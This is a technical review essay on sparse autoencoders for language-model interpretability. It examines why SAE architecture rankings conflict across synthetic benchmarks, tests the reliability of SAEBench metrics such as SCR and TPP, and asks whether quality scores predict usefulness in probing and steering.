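The width of the SAEs probably did differ. Korznikov and colleagues say they reused the hyperparameters of an earlier experiment on their own synthetic data, which had 3,200 features and SAEs with 3,200 latents to match. On SynthSAEBench this could mean 3,200 latents again or 16,384, one for each feature. A latent shared equally by m perpendicular features can have a cosine of at most 1/√m with each, so L latents shared among N perpendicular features can have an MMCS of at most √(L/N). This is 0.44 for 3,200 latents and 0.50 for 4,096. SynthSAEBench's features overlap a little, which raises these limits slightly, but not close to TopK's 0.825. That score needs more than 10,000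 latents, unless the team averaged over latents instead of features.

If the SAEs were that wide, the two teams gave their SAEs different problems. An SAE with 4,096 latents has too few to represent most features separately, and it can lower its squared error by mixing the features it lacks room for into the latents it has. The nested losses of a Matryoshka SAE may help it use its few latents for sensible general features. An SAE with a latent for every feature needs this help less. The table fits this account, since ranking the SAEs by reconstruction gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, whereas in the narrow SAEs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso the best reconstruction went with poor recovery.

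The scores also can't be compared directly, because MCC averages over only the 4,096 matched pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's best Matryoshka SAE had an MCC of 0.78, more than twice any Matryoshka score in the table. If the other 12,288 features have chance cosines of about 0.13 with their closest latents, the same SAE would have an MMCS of about 0.3. The difference in metrics exaggerates the gap between the studies, but it doesn't by itself explain why the order changed.

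Differences in training may also explain why the rankings differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had many dead latents at low L0, so they added an auxiliary loss that revives latents separately within each nested group. This improved the results, especially at low L0. They also tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues reused their settings from another dataset, so their Matryoshka SAEs may have had the full dead-latent problem. A wide SAE would probably make it worse, because more latents compete to be among the few that are active. Dead latents are a less convincing explanation at k = 100, where Matryoshka still ranks last.

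The results on Korznikov and colleagues' own synthetic data also suggest that training matters. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three architectures 7–9%. Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's strict limit on active latents for each input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. Yet TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to the batch average, and the gap in recovery is very large for such a small change. BatchTopK may simply have become stuck in a poor solution. One could test this by continuing to train a successful TopK SAE with the BatchTopK rule. If it kept its features, the difficulty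 would lie in finding the solution and not in the objective.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's success is an artifact of simplified data, because on Gemma-2 2B a trained TopK SAE did little better than versions with randomly fixed parts. But they also argue that the scores used on Gemma don't show whether an SAE has found real features. If so, the scores don't show that TopK failed to find them, which weakens the case that its earlier success was an artifact.

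Resolving the conflict would take little compute. An SAE of the recommended width trains on SynthSAEBench in 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. Testing four architectures at two widths and two sparsity levels, with five seeds each, would take 80 runs, or a little over a day at the smaller width and longer with the wide SAEs included. Each team could also calculate the other's score on the SAEs it already has, which would take even less compute. Until someone does this, the claim that Matryoshka SAEs recover features best on SynthSAEBench holds for narrow SAEs trained with the special auxiliary loss, and it may not hold for other SAEs.

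### Which structure the data contains

The ranking of SAEs on SynthSAEBench can also change when only one property of the data changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's firing strength the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with mean strengths between 4 and 5. Plain L1 SAEs usually do poorly, but at the high end they had the best MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can't explain.

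As the spread of firing strengths grew, MCC rose for every architecture, but F1 fell. The paper's explanation is that very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find, while very weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. The scoring may also contribute to the drop in F1. The generator sets negative strengths to zero, which affects about 31% of firings when the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 10. If the ground truth still counts these as firings, no SAE could detect them, and recall couldn't exceed about 0.69.

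This setting is extreme and may be nothing like a language model. But nobody knows how widely the true strengths vary in a language model, so we can't tell which part of the range to trust when choosing between L1 and Matryoshka SAEs.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, offer a general reason for such reversals. They argue that every SAE encoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged and will miss concepts arranged differently. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK latent fires when it is among the k largest, which depends mostly on the direction of the activation vector rather than its length, so TopK needs concepts to differ in angle. Because k is fixed, TopK also gives each concept the same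 number of latents, even though some concepts appear to need more dimensions than others. The days of the week, for example, form a circle in two dimensions.

Suppose a model represents three concepts by a short, a medium and a long vector in the same direction. A ReLU latent can respond to the short vector alone or the long one alone, but not to the medium one alone, because no flat boundary separates it from both of the others. TopK can't separate any of the three by angle. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension, and report that it finds concepts other SAEs miss.

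On this view, a synthetic dataset tends to favour whichever architecture shares its assumptions. Matching Pursuit's success on perpendicular levels is an example, and Matryoshka's lead on data where two thirds of the features belong to trees may be another. But shared assumptions aren't enough, since Matching Pursuit does badly on SynthSAEBench, which also has nearly perpendicular levels. A fixed k should be a handicap when the number of active features varies between inputs, as it does on SynthSAEBench, yet TopK came first in Korznikov and colleagues' run. An SAE's width and training can outweigh how well its encoder suits the data.

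Chanin and Garriga-Alonso press this objection further. SAEs fall short even on SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a linear direction, so they place the bottleneck in the architectures and their training. This challenges the common excuse that SAEs fail on language models because real features may not be linear directions. But since the synthetic data contains only linear features, the results can't rule out that nonlinear features also contribute to the failures on language models.

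*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions whether directions are the right unit and contrasts two ways to describe a concept that forms a curve or surface. One uses a fixed group of directions whose combinations contain the whole shape, as SAEs do. The other uses a set of landmark points on the shape. MCC suits neither description well because it matches each latent to a single direction, and a concept like the days of the week, which forms a circle, has no single direction to match. An SAE could represent the circle perfectly with a handful of latents and still get a mediocre score.

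Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building synthetic models on competing assumptions about features and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. This could show which assumptions are closest to the truth, provided the comparison uses behaviour that nobody used to design the data. A ranking that held across several of these models would also be more trustworthy than one from a single testbed, since it wouldn't depend on guessing the right geometry.

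## Testing a quality score before trusting its ranking

Nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found a language model's true features, so researchers rank SAEs by *proxy metrics*, which are scores that stand in for correctness. If two SAE variants trade places between a testbed and a language model, a noisy or misleading score may be the reason. Five checks help to find out:

1. Repeat the measurement with new random seeds, and retrain the SAEs too. A gap between two SAEs means little if repeats differ by as much.
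2. Score an untrained or partly random model. If it does about as well as a trained one, a high score isn't evidence of learned features.
3. Score a perfect answer, if one can build it. No flawed SAE should beat it.
4. Follow the score through training. It should normally rise.
5. On a testbed, correlate the score with how well the SAEs recover the known features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies all five to SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE scores, and recommends that researchers stop using two of those scores.

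### What the scores measure

*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For the concept "this text is in French", one picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between French and other text, trains a logistic-regression probe on only those latents, and measures its accuracy on new text. The original version, in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), uses five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

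The two scores that Chanin rejects come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, so it can tell the professions apart by gender. One then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on data that includes female professors and male nurses:

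SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased).

A_biased and A_ablated are the probe's accuracy before and after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the ablation closes 40% of the gap between A_biased and A_oracle, so SCR is 0.4.

*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. To compute it for "nurse", researchers zero the N latents that matter most to the "nurse" probe, measure how much accuracy each probe loses, and subtract the other probes' average loss from the "nurse" probe's loss. If the "nurse" probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.02 on average, TPP is 0.18. The choice of N is somewhat arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues focus on N = 20 in their SAEBench results, while Chanin treats N = 10 as standard.

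SAEBench also includes *automated interpretability*, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. Another test, RAVEL, edits one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same.

### Repeating the measurement

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on a single SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2 models. Because the SAE was the same in every run, any spread in its scores is noise from the evaluation.

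| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Noise as % of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

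The last column gives the gap that two SAEs, each scored once, must show before noise becomes an unlikely explanation at the 95% level. If s is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s comes from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.78 (from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) rather than the usual 1.96. For SCR with N = 10, the smallest reliable difference is therefore

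2.78 × √2 × 0.008 = 0.031.

An SAE that scores 0.19 has not reliably beaten one that scores 0.17. For TPP with N = 10, the mean score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.039, which is larger than the mean score.

Averaging over R seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold to t × s × √(2/R), where t now has 2R − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.3s for three seeds and 1.5s for five. Chanin reports 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too low by the paper's own formula. With three seeds, the threshold for SCR with N = 10 is 0.018. All these thresholds are rough, since with five runs the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. They also apply only to a single planned comparison, and picking the best of many noisy results requires a higher threshold.

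Karvonen and colleagues require every SAEBench score to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves this but hides how much the score depends on the seed.

Rerunning an evaluation with new seeds does not measure the noise that comes from training the SAE. To measure it, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants on Gemma-2 2B with three training seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. For 9 of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with N = 10, a different variant came first with each of the three seeds.

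That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If winners were random, all three would differ with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, so about 13 of 34 scores should show this pattern by chance. Chanin acknowledges the problem and relies on a breakdown of the variance instead. The choice of variant explains 39% of the variance in reconstruction error and 25% in sae-probes with k = 5, but only 9% in SCR and 10% in TPP (both with N = 10). In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven scores exceeded 20%, and four of them measure reconstruction or closely related properties.

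The low shares could also mean that the four variants are about equally good, in which case a sound score shouldn't separate them. Adding a variant known to be worse would show which explanation is right.

### Scoring untrained and partly random models

Chanin made two broken versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent fired at the right times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

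| SAE | Sparse probing, k = 5 | Automated interpretability | TPP, N = 10 | SCR, N = 10 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or automated interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. These scores therefore can't detect wrong decoder directions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model. The random SAE also did surprisingly well on probing, achieving about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

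SCR passes this check easily. Chanin says TPP does too, but its score drops by only 0.042, from 0.046 to 0.004. With three seeds per SAE, the smallest reliable difference is slightly larger, about 0.048, if the spreads in the paper are standard deviations.

Korznikov and colleagues made a harder comparison. They trained SAEs on real activations but froze some parts at random values. A *frozen decoder* has random directions and a trained encoder, and a *frozen encoder* has the opposite. In a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

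| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs, so current scores can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But no single frozen version matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder equals the trained SAE on RAVEL but scores 0.06 lower on probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

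Chanin's shuffled decoder makes the frozen decoder's probing result less surprising. Probing doesn't use the decoder, so freezing it removes nothing that the score measures directly. The frozen encoder is a fairer control for probing, and it does clearly worse.

The soft-frozen decoder also has room to learn, so it is not really a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any latent's direction, but a latent can respond to a feature without matching it exactly. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for a random pair of directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible cosine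 to 0.31. The RAVEL score then falls only to 0.681 and the probing score only to 0.637, which supports the researchers' view that these scores need little learning in the decoder.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They scored 100 latents per SAE by automated interpretability. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

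This is probably because a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe. Random layers preserve much of the information about which word came in, so an SAE can find many such latents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The SAEs had therefore learned different things, but the interpretability score did not reflect this.

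This failure doesn't always occur. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions in their smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They used one model family and one text dataset, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Sparse probing could give a random model a score of 0.74 and still rank better SAEs higher. But a high random score leaves less room between random and perfect, so noise must be lower to separate two good SAEs.

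### Scoring a perfect answer

Chanin could build a perfect SAE for SynthSAEBench because the benchmark's features are known by construction. Each of the SAE's 4,096 latents has the same direction as one of the first 4,096 features and fires exactly when that feature does. Chanin compared this SAE with 35 trained SAEs (five architectures at seven sparsity levels) on synthetic versions of the SAEBench tasks.

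With N = 10, the perfect SAE had a lower SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The perfect SAE has a latent for every feature used in the SCR tasks, so missing features can't be the reason.

The fixed N may explain why the perfect SAE doesn't come first. The unwanted signal in these tasks is one feature, or either of two, so a perfect SAE can remove it by losing one or two latents. But SCR zeroes ten, and some of the others may carry information that the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents benefits more, because zeroing each of them helps remove that feature. If this is right, the perfect SAE should come first when N equals the number of latents it needs to lose, which would be easy to test.

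### Following the score through training

Chanin also trained four quite different SAEs on Gemma-2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. With N at 50 or more, both TPP and SCR fell during training for all four SAEs. With N at 10, TPP rose for all of them, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. These declines total about 0.09 and 0.05 over the rest of training, which is more than the smallest reliable difference.

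Chanin says the decline implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes don't support this, because they leave out the untrained SAE and the first 100 million tokens. The random SAE in the earlier check also scored about zero on both measures. When Karvonen and colleagues introduced the scores in 2024, they started with untrained SAEs and found that both scores rose on average during training. SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million tokens. Both findings can be true if the scores rise quickly and then slowly decline.

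A slow decline in SCR and TPP scores could even be correct, because long training may make SAEs worse at isolating concepts. Reconstruction error keeps falling during training, but better reconstruction can come with worse features, as Matching Pursuit SAEs show. But scores on sae-probes, RAVEL and automated interpretability all improved over the same period, and it would be odd for longer training to improve those and harm only what SCR and TPP measure. Tracking SCR alongside the true recovery of features on SynthSAEBench would show whether the decline is real, at least for synthetic data.

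### Correlating the score with ground truth

Chanin correlated each score with MCC and F1, the two measures of feature recovery on SynthSAEBench, across the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing with k = 16 had a rank correlation with MCC of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task. But it saturated on the simplest tasks, where almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

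For TPP and SCR, the answer depends on N:

| Rank correlation with MCC | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Someone choosing between two SAEs by ablating 500 latents would tend to pick the worse one by SCR and the better one by TPP. However, TPP's correlation with F1 is negative at all three settings, ranging from −0.69 to −0.49. Chanin leniently counts a score as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, but TPP with N = 10 still fails.

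Reconstruction also does poorly on the same check. On Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data with rare features, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered far more of the features than the other three.

Chanin then changed the synthetic model itself. The correlation between SCR (at N = 10) and MCC was 0.90 when the features' strengths varied more widely, 0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers these differences too large to be noise and cites them as a main reason to avoid SCR.

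The swing between 0.90 and −0.10 is much less certain than it looks, because each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.05 to 0.99 for the first and −0.91 to 0.87 for the second. Sparse probing varied just as much on the same three models, with correlations of 0.90, 0.00 and 1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to an uneven relation between MCC and sparsity on that model and still recommends sparse probing. That may be right, but a similar explanation might also account for SCR's low correlation.

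Changing a minor setting gives better evidence that SCR is fragile, because the SAEs stay the same. Raising the batch size for probe training from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54 across 39 SAEs, including the controls. Users have no reason to expect batch size to affect which SAE is best.

### Judging scores on a model that those scores helped to justify

Part of this evidence is circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that SynthSAEBench is realistic partly on the grounds that it reproduced SAEBench's rankings, such as the lead of Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin then used SynthSAEBench to judge the SAEBench scores. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead in SAEBench comes from their scores on sparse probing, RAVEL, feature absorption, SCR and TPP. If SCR and TPP are unreliable, their agreement with SynthSAEBench is not good evidence that SynthSAEBench is realistic, which also weakens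 the case against SCR and TPP that relies on SynthSAEBench.

The reseeds, the damaged SAEs and the training curves avoid this circularity because they all come from Gemma and need no synthetic data. A quality score's failure on synthetic data is also stronger evidence than its success. SCR is based on the assumption that a good SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents, so an SAE that does this perfectly should get a high SCR score whether or not the data resembles a language model's. Sparse probing's high correlations are evidence about Gemma only if SynthSAEBench resembles Gemma in the ways that matter for probing.

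Whether a quality score fails on synthetic data can depend on details of the setup, such as the number of latents in the SAE. Zeroing 500 latents removes 12% of a synthetic SAE with 4,096 latents, but only 1.5% of the SAEs with 32,768 latents that Chanin trained on Gemma. TPP with N = 500 correlates well with MCC on synthetic data but falls during training on Gemma.

Chanin acknowledges several of these limits. SynthSAEBench is one kind of synthetic model, the training curves come from one language model, and the four long training runs used one seed each. Three seeds are the minimum for splitting the variance among the Matryoshka variants, and the shorter training of those variants may not have converged. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so neither can be checked against ground truth. Chanin also says that passing every check would not prove that a score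 is correct on a language model.

Despite the doubts about individual results, the case against TPP with N = 10 is strong, because the score is too noisy on Gemma for most comparisons. The case against SCR with N = 10 is weaker. SCR fails the perfect-answer check and falls during training for two of the four SAEs, but its noise is moderate, it separates trained from random SAEs, and it correlates with MCC on the main synthetic model. Both scores are still used. For example, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports them for 2 to 100 ablated latents.

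Models trained on board games partly avoid the circularity, because they learn in the ordinary way and the position on the board provides known concepts to look for. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs found much more of this structure in trained chess models than in random ones. But a chess model may not represent the board in the terms that people use, so a low score could still come from the choice of concepts.

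## Whether quality scores predict usefulness

A quality score can pass all five checks in the previous section and still predict poorly which SAE will be most useful. Researchers test this by comparing quality scores with results on downstream tasks. They often include simple methods that need no SAE, such as logistic regression, because the ranking of SAEs matters little if one of these methods does the task better.

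### Reconstruction against the other SAEBench scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They covered seven architectures, widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Papers that introduce a new architecture usually report how well it reconstructs activations at a given L0. SAEBench measures this by *loss recovered*,

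(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the language model's loss (its error in predicting the next token), H* is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these losses are 2.5, 2.6 and 7.5, the SAE recovers 98%.

SAEBench has seven other scores. Five of them (sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) work as described earlier, and the sixth measures feature absorption. For the seventh, *unlearning*, researchers set the latents that fire on biology text to negative values, then check whether the model fails questions about hazardous biology while still answering questions on other subjects.

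On Gemma with L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on reconstruction but had the best results on five of the eight scores at L0 values from 40 to 200. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Gated SAEs did better than P-Annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

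Matryoshka's lead grew with the number of latents. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every architecture. But SCR fell for most architectures while generally rising for Matryoshka, and absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide SAEs split general concepts into narrow ones, and that Matryoshka's nested groups help prevent this. SCR removes a fixed number of latents, and so a smaller share of a wide SAE, which could also explain the decline, but the decline persisted when they varied that number.

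Matryoshka often lost its lead at L0 values above 200, and its advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. The five scores on which Matryoshka did best include SCR and TPP, which Chanin considers unreliable, so the best evidence for Matryoshka comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

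None of those three is a practical task. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. Unlearning is closer to practical use, and ReLU SAEs, which reconstruct activations worst, did about as well on it as the others. But Gemma-2-2B scored well enough on only one of the existing biology question sets for it to be used, so the test could easily have missed a difference. SAEBench is therefore good evidence that reconstruction doesn't predict other quality scores, but weaker evidence about whether it predicts usefulness.

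### Probing with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help people train classifiers on a language model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen as in sparse probing. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

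Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that scores best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. This avoids overstating SAE performance, as trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. On Gemma-2-9B with plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding options can lower the test score because a method sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

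SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs should have helped more with such poor data, since their latents offer ready-made concepts and the probe has less to learn. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translation, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

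The choice of baseline affected the result. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method used only the last token's activation, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes instead used each latent's highest value across all tokens. The rate fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use all the tokens too, by learning how much weight to put on each. They suspect that an earlier report of SAE probes beating ordinary ones relied on a weak baseline.

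The same team also compared eight SAE architectures, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Probing results improved slightly from the oldest architecture to the newest, Matryoshka, but the trend was not significant. A trend test on eight points could miss a moderate gain by one architecture, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage for Matryoshka. However, Matryoshka had no clear lead in probing, a practical task, despite its large lead on some SAEBench scores.

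### Steering and concept detection on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to write about it. It used two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

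For steering, most of the methods add a direction to the model's activations while it responds to an instruction. A language model then rates the response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

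The table shows the nine methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both tasks, averaged over the four layers, with ranks added in brackets.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 (4) | 0.894 (1) |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 (3) | 0.543 (2) |
| Difference in means | 0.942 (1) | 0.239 (3) |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.695 (8) | 0.165 (4) |
| SAE, latent chosen by data | 0.917 (5) | 0.157 (5) |
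| LAT | 0.712 (7) | 0.127 (6) |
| PCA | 0.652 (9) | 0.105 (7) |
| Linear probe | 0.940 (2) | 0.098 (8) |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 (6) | 0.026 (9) |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both tasks. A supervised steering vector is trained only to make the model write responses like the positive examples. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT does the same for the differences between pairs of activations.

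Even simple methods beat SAEs at both detection and steering, but inaccurate labels explain much of the detection result. Wu and colleagues took each concept from an automatic description of an SAE latent and then used that latent as the SAE's detector. If the description was wrong, the latent detected something else, while the other methods were trained on examples of the concept as described. Choosing instead the latent that best separated the training examples closed 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and difference in means. It did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

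The detection task may also be too easy. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, about the same as the better SAE result. Texts that a language model writes about a concept probably share a lot of vocabulary.

### Whether the two tasks agree on the order of methods

The ranks in the table correlate at only ρ = 0.33 (Kendall's τ 0.22), with an approximate 95% interval of −0.44 to 0.82. For comparison, steering rankings from any two of the four layers correlate at 0.95 to 0.98, and detection rankings correlate at 0.54 to 0.93. Detection and steering rankings from the same layer correlate at only 0.18 to 0.58, so changing the task alters the order more than changing the layer or the model usually does.

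Some of the detection order is probably noise, since the top six methods score within 0.03 of each other. The linear probe's drop from detection to steering is too large for noise to explain. At every layer, it beats the label-chosen SAE latent on detection by at least 0.19 but loses to it on steering.

A direction that detects a concept well can still steer badly. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is an unrelated signal. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly c, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But changing c moves the activation only along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation raises c by 2 but also lowers n by 1. Difference in means gives (1, 0), because n averages out if it is unrelated to the concept.

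An SAE can avoid this problem because it has separate encoder and decoder directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, expect the encoder to detect features and the decoder to represent them, so they steer with the decoder, as Wu and colleagues did. SAEs still steered poorly on AxBench, so their poor performance there must have another cause.

The second track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries one variable. In a multiple-choice task, for example, the variable might be the position of the right answer. Researchers take the features that the method identified and replace their values with those from another prompt. If the method has found the right features, the model's answer changes as it would if only that variable had changed.

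Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns suitable directions from examples of such swaps, did best on this track. SAE features were no better than neurons (here, the ordinary dimensions of the activation). DAS has the advantage of training on the task, but neurons need no training. In sparse probing on SAEBench, by contrast, probes on SAE features clearly beat probes on the same number of neurons for every SAE. SAE features therefore seem better than neurons for detecting concepts, but no better for changing a specific variable in the model's computation.

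The best L0 also depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues found that low values often make latents easier for people to interpret, moderate values suit SCR, and values above 400 suit RAVEL and TPP. Kantamneni and colleagues got better probing results from SAEs with higher L0. An SAE chosen because its latents are easy to interpret may therefore be worse for classification.

### Interpretability scores and steering

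Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, measured how well an SAE's interpretability score predicts its usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five architectures and six levels of L0 on each of three language models. They ranked the SAEs by SAEBench's automated interpretability score and by AxBench's steering score. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score therefore also had the higher steering score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

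That figure may overstate how well quality scores predict usefulness when someone is choosing between architectures, which are normally compared at a similar L0. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at L0 values of 160 and 320, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. The average over the six levels was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the overall correlation probably exists because L0 affects both scores.

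Wang and colleagues say everything else is fixed in these comparisons, but each L0 group has 15 SAEs drawn from all three language models. Differences between the models could therefore raise or lower the correlation. In the groups where the language model is fixed, the correlations are 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, although L0 varies within each group.

Both scores also depend on the automatic description of each latent. The steering judge checks whether the output contains the described concept, so a wrong description lowers both scores, even if the latent has some other strong and consistent effect. This would produce some positive correlation even if interpretable latents were no better at steering. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation, and without repeated measurements we can't tell which effect is larger.

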